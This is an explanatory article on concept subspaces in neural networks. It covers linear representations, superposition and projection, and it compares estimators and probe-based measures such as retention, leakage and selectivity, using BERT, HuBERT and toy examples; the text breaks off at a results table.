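# Concept subspaces in neural networks: how they are found and how their effect on decisions is measured

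## Activations, concepts and subspaces

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of unlabelled numbers. A concept subspace is a set of directions in the space of those numbers that researchers propose as the network's representation of something people can recognise, such as the gender of a person in a sentence, whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a statement is true. If the proposal is right for a given network, researchers can read the concept from these numbers while the network runs, and perhaps change or remove it.

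Research on concept subspaces is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and it has grown fast. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted new papers that mention by name the hypothesis behind most of this work, and found 11 for 2023 and 447 for 2025. It is often easy to find a concept in the numbers inside a network. It is much harder to show that those numbers affect the network's decisions, and methods for showing this can give conflicting results.

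### Layers, activations and the residual stream

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a chain of functions, called layers. The first layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, from the input. Each later layer computes a new vector from the previous one, and the last step gives a probability for every possible output. The vector at one layer for one input is an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, usually one that the layer computes by passing a weighted sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

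Today's language models are transformers, and there the chain has a particular shape. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. After that, no layer replaces the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to what is already there:

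final state = starting vector + all attention outputs + all feedforward outputs.

An attention block carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. A feedforward block works at a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A block "reads" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its coordinates and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream sums these added vectors, but each one is a non-linear function of the stream's earlier state.

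The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore pass information to each other through different subspaces of the stream. What one layer adds stays there until another cancels it, so an investigator can find information in the stream that no later layer uses.

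### From single neurons to directions

In the simplest case, one neuron represents one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one concept seem to be rare in large language models.

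The architecture gives no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate axis of the residual stream. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the network computes exactly the same function, even though the number in each coordinate changes. Researchers usually describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

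In trained models, some axes of the residual stream do stand out, even though the algebra gives none of them a special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream, and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. When they trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed essentially as well as before. They provisionally attribute the extreme values to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

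Inside a feedforward block the axes do matter, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. But if a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Each can still have its own direction, because the number of almost perpendicular directions in n dimensions grows exponentially with n, even though only n can be exactly perpendicular. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. One of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* placed five features in a plane as the points of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature that is on at strength 1 also shows up at strength 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. This interference is tolerable if few features are on at once.

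The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that, in the word vectors a language model learns, each relationship between words is characterised by a roughly constant offset. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the famous example that if you subtract the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and add "Woman", the nearest word vector is "Queen". In a two-dimensional illustration, where the horizontal axis stands for royalty and the vertical axis for gender, man could be at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1) and king at (4, 0). The result is then (4, 1), which is where queen should be if the offset from king to queen is the same as the offset from man to woman.

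Elhage, Hume and colleagues generalize this into the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have directions W1 and W2 and are present with strengths x1 and x2, the activation is x1·W1 + x2·W2. They expect this because a layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction.

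It is unclear how far the claim holds. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's in its activations with 99% accuracy, but could tell black stones from white ones, the distinction investigators tried first, with only 62 to 75%. Taken alone, the lower figure looks like evidence against the hypothesis, even though the activations contain a direction for a slightly different concept.

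The hypothesis is false as a claim about all features, since some concepts need several dimensions and others follow curves, but nearly impossible to refute if it covers only some features. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data for each claim, which seems to be the only way to make it testable.

### Span, projection and complement

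The rest of the subject requires only a little linear algebra, which readers can picture on a sheet of paper with an origin marked in the middle.

The span of a list of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling them and adding the results. For example, the span of (1, 1) is the diagonal line through the origin. Adding (2, 2) to the list doesn't change the span, because it lies on the same line, but adding (1, 0) expands the span to the whole plane. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept as a set of possible labels, such as 28 professions, and a concept subspace as the span of a list of vectors. If the list has only one vector, the subspace is a line and is called a concept direction. This definition allows any subspace to be proposed for any concept, so further tests are needed to judge whether the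 proposed subspace fits the concept.

Orthogonal projection finds the part of an activation that lies in the subspace. When the subspace is a line, this is the point where a perpendicular from the activation meets the line. If the columns of a matrix U are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the projection is P = UU^T, where U^T is U with rows and columns exchanged. For the diagonal line, U has the single column (1, 1)/√2, and P turns the activation (3, 1) into (2, 2). Projecting again changes nothing, because (2, 2) is already on the line.

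The remainder is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). It lies in the complement, the set of directions perpendicular to the subspace, which on the sheet is the other diagonal. Every activation splits in exactly one way into a part in the subspace and a part in the complement. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a one-dimensional concept subspace has a 4,095-dimensional complement, where many directions could hold further traces of the concept.

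A basis is a set of axes for a subspace, and the same subspace has infinitely many. Measuring along the sheet's diagonals instead of its edges changes the coordinates of the point (3, 1) to roughly (2.83, 1.41), but the sheet stays the same. P is also the same for every choice of perpendicular unit axes within the subspace. Evidence that gender and number lie in a plane therefore does not establish that the first axis is gender and the second is number, because that is a claim about the basis.

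Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a direction for reading a concept and a direction for shifting it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. For example, a reader w computes the weighted sum w·h from an activation h, while a shift v is added to h. If w and v are both (1, 1) and a change of units doubles every horizontal coordinate, v becomes (2, 1), but w has to become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors now point in different directions, although w·v is still 2. Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the units, and so does a subspace's orthogonal complement. Training a classifier to read a concept and then adding its weights to the activation to change that concept therefore assumes that the direction for reading the concept also works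 for shifting it.

### Measuring a change in a decision

A decision here is the network's choice among possible answers, either a class for an image or the next token for a text. The network first computes a score for each answer, called the class score in a classifier and the logit in a language model. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final state of the residual stream by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to 1.

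Dividing one probability by another cancels that total, so the log odds between two answers, log(p(A)/p(B)), equal the logit of A minus the logit of B. Log odds suit questions about a single contrast, such as "her" against "his". Raising both logits by the same amount does not change the log odds.

Probability is easier to understand than log odds, but it compresses differences near 0 and 1. With only two possible answers, raising the log odds of A from 0 to 2 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising them from 4 to 6 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.998. Both changes add 2 to the log odds, but someone who looked only at probabilities would call the second negligible.

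Neither measure includes changes in the probabilities of all the other answers. To include them, researchers compare the whole output distribution before a change, p, with the one after it, q, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of p·log(p/q). This is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It does not show which answer became more likely, and it depends on the order of the distributions. For the move from 0.50 to 0.88, it is 0.43 with p first and 0.33 with q first. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, adds the divergences in both orders in a method for finding a gender direction, to penalise both likely tokens that become unlikely and unlikely tokens that become likely.

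The same post gives a pair of inputs, "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". An experimenter runs the network on the first (the base input) and then on the second (the source input), and compares the outputs. The change in output from replacing the whole input is the total effect, and other effects are measured against it. For example, if the log odds between "pink" and "blue" move by 3 when the entire sentence changes, and by 1.5 when only the part of the activation in the concept subspace changes, the subspace accounts for half of the total effect for that pair.

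### Readable, influential, in use

People confuse three questions about a concept and a location in a network. The first is whether the concept can be read from the activations there. The second is whether changing those activations would change the output. The third is whether the network uses the concept there in normal operation, so that on ordinary inputs a change in the concept affects the output through those activations.

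Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the path from input to activation) from its use (the path from activation to output). They stress that a classifier trained on activations tests only the formation. Use needs a further distinction, between whether changing an activation can change the output and whether the network carries the concept through that activation when it processes real inputs. An experimenter can push an activation to values that no real input produces, and a change in the output then shows only the first.

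A network small enough to solve by hand shows how the three differ. Its input contains a concept c, which is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Its activation has three coordinates, h1 = c, h2 = c and h3 = 0. Its output is z = h1 + 2·h3, which we can interpret as the log odds of "are" against "is" as the next word.

| Coordinate | Value when c = −1 | Value when c = +1 | Weight in z | Is c readable there? | Does z depend on it? | Share of the total effect |
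|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
| h2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no | yes | 0 |

Switching c from −1 to +1 raises z from −1 to +1 and the probability of "are" from 0.27 to 0.73. The switch shifts the activation by v = (2, 2, 0), and the output weights are w = (1, 0, 2), so the total effect on z is w·v = 1·2 + 0·2 + 2·0 = 2, all of it from h1. h2 also encodes c perfectly, but it doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0. Setting h3 to 1 directly would raise z by 2, as much as switching c does, but no input changes h3.

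So h1 carries the whole effect, but neither v nor w points along it. An investigator with only the activations could not tell h1 from h2, and one with only the output weights would rank h3 first. Later sections measure this network with each method.

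## Finding a subspace with labelled examples

The most direct way to look for a concept subspace starts with inputs that people have labelled, such as sentences marked singular or plural. Researchers run the network on each input and record the activation at a chosen layer. They then use an estimator, a rule that computes a subspace from these activations and their labels. Different estimators can give different subspaces for the same data.

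### One direction for two classes

For a concept with two values, the simplest estimator is the mean difference, Δμ = μ1 − μ0, where μ0 and μ1 are the average activations of the two classes. The averages lie further apart along this direction than along any other. The estimator does not account for how widely the examples in each class scatter around their average.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for the scatter. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, give its direction as

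w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together among examples of the same class. Each activation h gets a score w·h, and this w maximises the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them.

For example, suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The mean difference is (2, 0), while LDA gives a multiple of (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first coordinate cancels noise the two share. If the noise is normally distributed and the classes are equally common, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 84% of examples correctly along the mean difference and 95% along the LDA direction.

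*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for a direction used to read a concept and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, (1, −0.8) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the LDA direction by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of the mean difference, so anyone who knows the covariance can compute either direction from the other.

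Logistic regression is the most common choice. It fits a weight vector w and an offset b, and turns w·h + b into a probability for one of the classes. Training minimises the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA with unlimited data.

In practice, there are often fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained logistic regression on 50 images with a concept and 50 without it, using activations of the image classifier ResNet50. For all 148 concepts, it separated the training images perfectly. When the classes are perfectly separated, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the direction depends on the training algorithm.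 One such algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, while another, Adam, gives a significantly different solution.

LDA fails when examples are scarce, because the covariance matrix Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to each diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. A very large λ gives roughly the direction of the mean difference, and a smaller λ corrects more for the scatter.

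The choice of method can matter a great deal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three methods for predicting which side wins when instructions conflict, using Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. At their best layers, the mean difference reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.81, a covariance-adjusted version of it reached 0.97, and logistic regression reached 0.92. The three methods found distinct directions. The mean difference was barely more accurate than a classifier that used only surface features of the inputs, without the activations, which reached about 0.80.

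### Several classes, and how many dimensions

With K classes, each estimator produces several vectors, and their span is the concept subspace.

| Estimator | Vectors that span the subspace | What it optimises | Dimensions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weight vector per class | Probability of the correct label | K, or K − 1 after centring |
| LDA | Eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹Σb, where Σb is the covariance of the class means | Variance between classes relative to variance within them | K − 1 |
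| Principal components of class means | Directions along which the class means vary most | Variance among the class means | K, or K − 1 after centring |
| Covariance with the label | Covariance of the activation with each class indicator | Covariance between activation and label | K − 1 |

The K − 1 arises because two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and K points lie in a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Centring the K vectors means subtracting their average from each one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) notes that logistic regression's weight vectors are defined only up to a shared shift. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every class's score by the same amount, so centring doesn't change the predictions.

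The covariance estimator replaces each label with K indicators, one per class, which are 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the others. The covariance of the activation with the indicator for class k equals pk·(μk − μ), where pk is the share of examples in the class, μk is the class mean and μ is the overall mean. The estimator therefore finds the span of the centred class means. For two classes, it gives a multiple of the difference between the class means.

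Researchers often want fewer dimensions than these limits allow. They can rank the directions by how much covariance each one explains and keep the top ones. For *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts with examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals. They computed the covariance between the model's activations and the output matrix's vectors for the correct answers, then kept the smallest number of directions whose squared strengths made up 98% of the total. This gave roughly 60 to 74 of 4,096 dimensions, and the number fell from 69 to 61 as they added data for the estimate. They caution that no single number is the true one, because the result depends on the estimator and the threshold.

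Another way is to find the smallest subspace from which a classifier can predict the concept well. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tried one dimension, then two, and so on, each time training a projection together with a small non-linear classifier. They stopped when accuracy came within 5 percentage points of the best they could achieve. To predict 45 part-of-speech tags, they needed 5 or 6 dimensions in ELMo, an older network that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and 4 to 10 in BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words.

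These estimators return at most K − 1 dimensions for K classes, but a concept can need far fewer. For example, 45 classes represented by points spaced around a circle take up only two dimensions, and a linear classifier with one weight vector per class can still distinguish them all.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues test each candidate subspace with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations. They probe for the target concept, which the subspace is supposed to carry, and for another concept, which it should not affect.

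| Measure | How to compute it | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the target inside the subspace | Accuracy on the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label |
| Leakage | Accuracy on the target in the complement | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Accuracy on the whole activation |
| Purity | Error on the other concept inside the subspace | Error of always guessing the commonest label | Error on the whole activation |
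| Interference | Error on the other concept in the complement | Error on the whole activation | Error of always guessing the commonest label |

Retention and leakage together measure containment, which is whether the subspace holds all the readable information about the target. Purity and interference measure disentanglement, which is whether the subspace is separate from the other concept. The scores have limits because a projection cannot add linearly readable information. Measured scores can fall slightly outside these limits, because a probe with fewer inputs sometimes generalises better.

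The measures require three separate sets of data: one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probes and one to compute the scores. Earlier studies of concept erasure often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same data. This can hide cases where the subspace captures the concept only in the examples used to find it.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector. The table gives percentages, with profession as the other concept for the gender subspaces and vice versa. It also includes LEACE, an erasure method that rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions and then takes their covariance with the label.

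| Target and estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
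| Profession, best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Profession, random subspace | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession, LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |

For gender, logistic regression and LEACE have the same retention, 99.3%, but find different subspaces. A new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the logistic regression subspace is removed. Removing the LEACE subspace instead lowers accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the most common label. More than one subspace can therefore have high retention, and a claim about the shape of "the" gender subspace may be true of only some of them.

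Naowarat and colleagues attribute this to redundant information in the activations. Redundancy is probably part of the explanation, but the two-coordinate example above shows that leakage can also arise without a second copy of the concept, because the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one to remove. Removing the LDA direction (1, −0.8) leaves variation along (0.8, 1), where a threshold still classifies 68% of examples correctly. If you remove the mean difference instead, only the second coordinate remains, and accuracy falls to 50%.

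This also explains why some results in the table match or nearly match. The part of an activation that LEACE assigns to the concept contains the same readable information as the LDA scores, so LEACE and LDA have the same retention and purity. The remaining part contains the same readable information as the complement of the covariance subspace, so LEACE and the covariance subspace differ by at most 0.1 points on leakage and interference.

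Removing one concept's subspace can leave a second concept mostly intact even when removing the second concept's subspace damages the first. Removing the LEACE gender subspace raises the error in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing the LEACE profession subspace raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender subspace is a single direction, so it can hold little information about 28 professions, while the profession subspace has enough dimensions to hold information about gender too.

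Naowarat and colleagues repeated the study on copies of BERT further trained to predict professions. In those copies, a random subspace retained 84.1% accuracy on profession, the same as the whole activation, so high retention there can't be used to tell whether an estimator found a special subspace. The LEACE gender subspace also leaked more in those copies, at 68.5%.

### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

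The same authors studied two concepts, phone (speech sound) and speaker identity, in HuBERT, a transformer trained on speech. They estimated the subspaces on five hours of speech from 40 people. For the probes, they used speech from 40 other people, with 240 minutes for training and 100 minutes for testing. All three sets contained the same 39 phones.

For phones, the whole activation gives 87.8% accuracy, and guessing the most common phone gives 7.8%. Logistic regression retains 87.0% but leaks 85.6%, while LEACE retains 82.6% and leaks 29.6%. LEACE leaks much less than logistic regression, but still well above the zero leakage it guarantees on the data used to fit it.

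A probe identifies speakers with 79.9% accuracy from the whole activation, compared with 2.7% for guessing. For new speakers, the probe is more accurate from outside the LEACE subspace (54.4% leakage) than from inside it (48.9% retention). When Naowarat and colleagues instead estimated the subspace on the 40 speakers they used for the probes, leakage fell to 2.7% and retention came close to its best value. A subspace estimated from 40 speakers can therefore capture what distinguishes those speakers without generalizing to others.

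They then estimated the subspace on 1,172 speakers and varied its size:

| Dimensions, out of 768 | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

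More speakers and more dimensions both help, but a larger subspace also captures other information. With 500 dimensions, containment looks good, but a probe inside the speaker subspace also identifies about 70% of phones correctly. With all 768, containment is perfect because the subspace is the entire space. High retention and low leakage are therefore impressive only if the subspace is small or purity is also high.

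Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended set of labels, such as faces or the world's languages. Researchers can only sample such labels, but the subspace also has to work for the ones they did not sample.

### Did the probe find the concept or learn it?

All four measures depend on probes, which are themselves trained models. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any property of the input, whether or not the network has done anything to represent it. High accuracy may then show only that the probe learned the task.

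Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe with a control task. This takes a real task, such as predicting a word's part of speech, and replaces the correct labels with random ones. Each word in the vocabulary gets one label, so if "dog" is labelled "adverb", it keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

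On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was therefore 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising random labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

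Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network represents a concept. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech. A probe on a version of ELMo with untrained context-processing layers still reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

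Hernandez and Andreas needed 256 dimensions for random part-of-speech labels in ELMo, compared with 5 or 6 for the real ones. But when the task was to predict which word another word depends on, the real and control tasks needed similar numbers of dimensions, perhaps because the control task was too easy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. A real tagger has to decide from context whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but in a control task "love" always has the same label, so the best possible model just memorises the label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which uses prompts to probe a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's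 other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels as well as how well they are predicted, and it doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on the activations of models reasoning step by step, to predict whether copying an activation into another run will recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations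 at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A control task for memorisation does not show whether a probe relies on things that tend to occur with the concept, such as fields and fences in images of horses. To test for this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe to detect a concept, such as horses, and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as its only "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.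 The ordinary probes therefore probably also relied heavily on things that occur with the concept.

### When data determine a subspace

Even with unlimited data and no misleading correlations, labels may not pick out a single subspace. Tang and colleagues prove a result about when they do. They consider a family of tasks that share a concept subspace. In task t, the label of an input x is

y = (Uβt)·x + noise.

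The columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and the r numbers in βt are their weights in task t. The inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Λ.

The proof starts by averaging x·y over many examples of each task. If the noise is uncorrelated with x, this average approaches ΛUβt. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ leaves Uβt, a vector in the concept subspace. If the tasks are varied enough that their βt span all r dimensions, these vectors span the whole subspace. For example, if U spans the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and two tasks have weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), the procedure gives (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which span the plane.

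Labelled examples can identify the subspace, but not the axes within it. For any rotation R, replacing U with UR and βt with Rᵀβt gives exactly the same predictions, because RRᵀ is the identity.

The proposition requires a separate average of x·y for each task, because pooling all the tasks gives an average of zero if the βt average to zero. It also requires a known, invertible covariance Λ. In their experiments on Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues use the covariance between activations and answers without multiplying by Λ⁻¹. This gives the span of ΛU, which equals the span of U only if Λ does not mix the subspace with its complement. So the proposition alone does not guarantee that their estimated subspace is correct.

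### The toy network

Λ must have an inverse, which rules out the exact copies that cause the problem in the previous section's toy network. That network has h1 = c, h2 = c and h3 = 0, and its output z = h1 + 2·h3 uses only the first copy. If both values of c are equally common, guessing c gives 50% accuracy.

| Direction | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| h1 alone, (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| h2 alone, (0, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
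| h1 and h2 equally, (1, 1, 0) | 100% | 50% |
| h3 alone, (0, 0, 1) | 50% | 100% |

h1 alone predicts c perfectly, but so does its complement, because the complement contains h2. The same is true the other way round. Retention and leakage are identical for the coordinate the network uses and the one it never reads, and a larger dataset or a better probe would not separate them.

Changing the estimator does not help either. The class means are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 2, 0). The principal component of the class means and the covariance with the label lie along the same line, as do the logistic regression weights if they start at zero. LDA also gives this line, but it needs the small constant λ because there is no scatter within the classes. This shared direction has perfect containment, with full retention and no leakage beyond guessing, even though half of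 it is a copy that has no effect on the output.

Adding noise breaks the tie, but LDA can then favour the wrong coordinate. Suppose h1 and h2 have independent noise with variances 1 and ¼. On these two coordinates, LDA divides each mean difference by the noise variance and gets (2, 8). It gives h2, the copy the network doesn't use, four times the weight of h1, the copy it does use, because h2 is less noisy.

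## Finding subspaces without labels and dividing a decision among them

A search that uses labels can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers can instead look for subspaces in the structure of the activations and work out afterwards what each one means, for example by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Knowing what a subspace means does not show how much it contributes to an output, so researchers measure this by dividing the output into shares, one for each subspace.

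### Clustering activations that share a subspace

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, argue that a single direction is often not enough to represent a concept, because one concept can look very different from image to image (players' shirts, for example, come in many colours). They therefore search image classifiers for multidimensional subspaces. At a given layer, the classifier computes one vector for each location in a grid over the image, and the search uses these vectors from many images.

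The method builds on *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) and has three steps:

1. Write each vector as a weighted sum of the other vectors, using as few of them as possible.
2. Link vectors i and j with strength |cij| + |cji|, where cij is the weight of vector i in the sum for vector j. Then divide the vectors into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
3. Compute the principal components of each cluster and keep enough of them to span it. Their span is the concept subspace.

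This works because reconstructing a vector in a k-dimensional subspace takes at most k other vectors from that subspace. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) lie in a plane, while (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 5) lie on a line. The third vector is the sum of the first two, and the fifth is 5 times the fourth, so links form within the plane and within the line but not between them. A method that clusters by distance could easily group these vectors wrongly, because (0, 0, 1) is closer to all three vectors in the plane than to (0, 0, 5). *Self-Expressive Decompositions for Matrix Approximation and Clustering* (2015) notes that the self-expressive method's guarantees require at least k linearly independent vectors from each k-dimensional subspace.

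For the class "basketball" in the image classifier VGG16, the clusters corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. Principal component analysis of the same layer gave less coherent directions, and none for the ball. The comparison was visual and covered a few classes, so it is only weak evidence that the network uses these subspaces.

### Splitting the space into nearly independent parts

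Sparse subspace clustering assigns each vector to one cluster. This suits an image patch that shows only a ball, but an activation in a language model can encode the current word, the previous word and the topic at once. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) therefore splits the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, so that every activation has a component in each.

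Huang and Hahn start from the idea that superposition causes the least interference between features that never occur together. If the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "a", so the features for these two words can share dimensions without interfering. A group of such features acts like a variable that takes one value at a time. Huang and Hahn trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions, with the features split into two groups of 20 and at most one feature from each group active at a time. The network put each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular.

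Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for such subspaces using only activations. It learns a rotation of the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, each of which is a subspace. It finds each activation's nearest neighbour within each block and adjusts the rotation to minimise the average distance to these neighbours.

To see why this helps, suppose one group has three features in the horizontal plane and another has two features on the vertical axis. If the blocks are the plane and the axis, the activations in the plane's block lie on three lines, so neighbours are close. If a block instead mixes a horizontal axis with the vertical one, it contains combinations of features from both groups, so the activations spread out and neighbours are further apart. Roughly, the method makes the blocks as statistically independent as it can.

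The method must also determine the block sizes. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. It merges two blocks if this value, divided by their total number of dimensions, is above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a language model in which earlier studies had traced how certain pieces of information affect the output. For each subspace in turn, they replaced the part of an activation in that subspace with its value from a different input and measured how much the output changed. If a single subspace carries the information, it should account for most of the change. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly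 all the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
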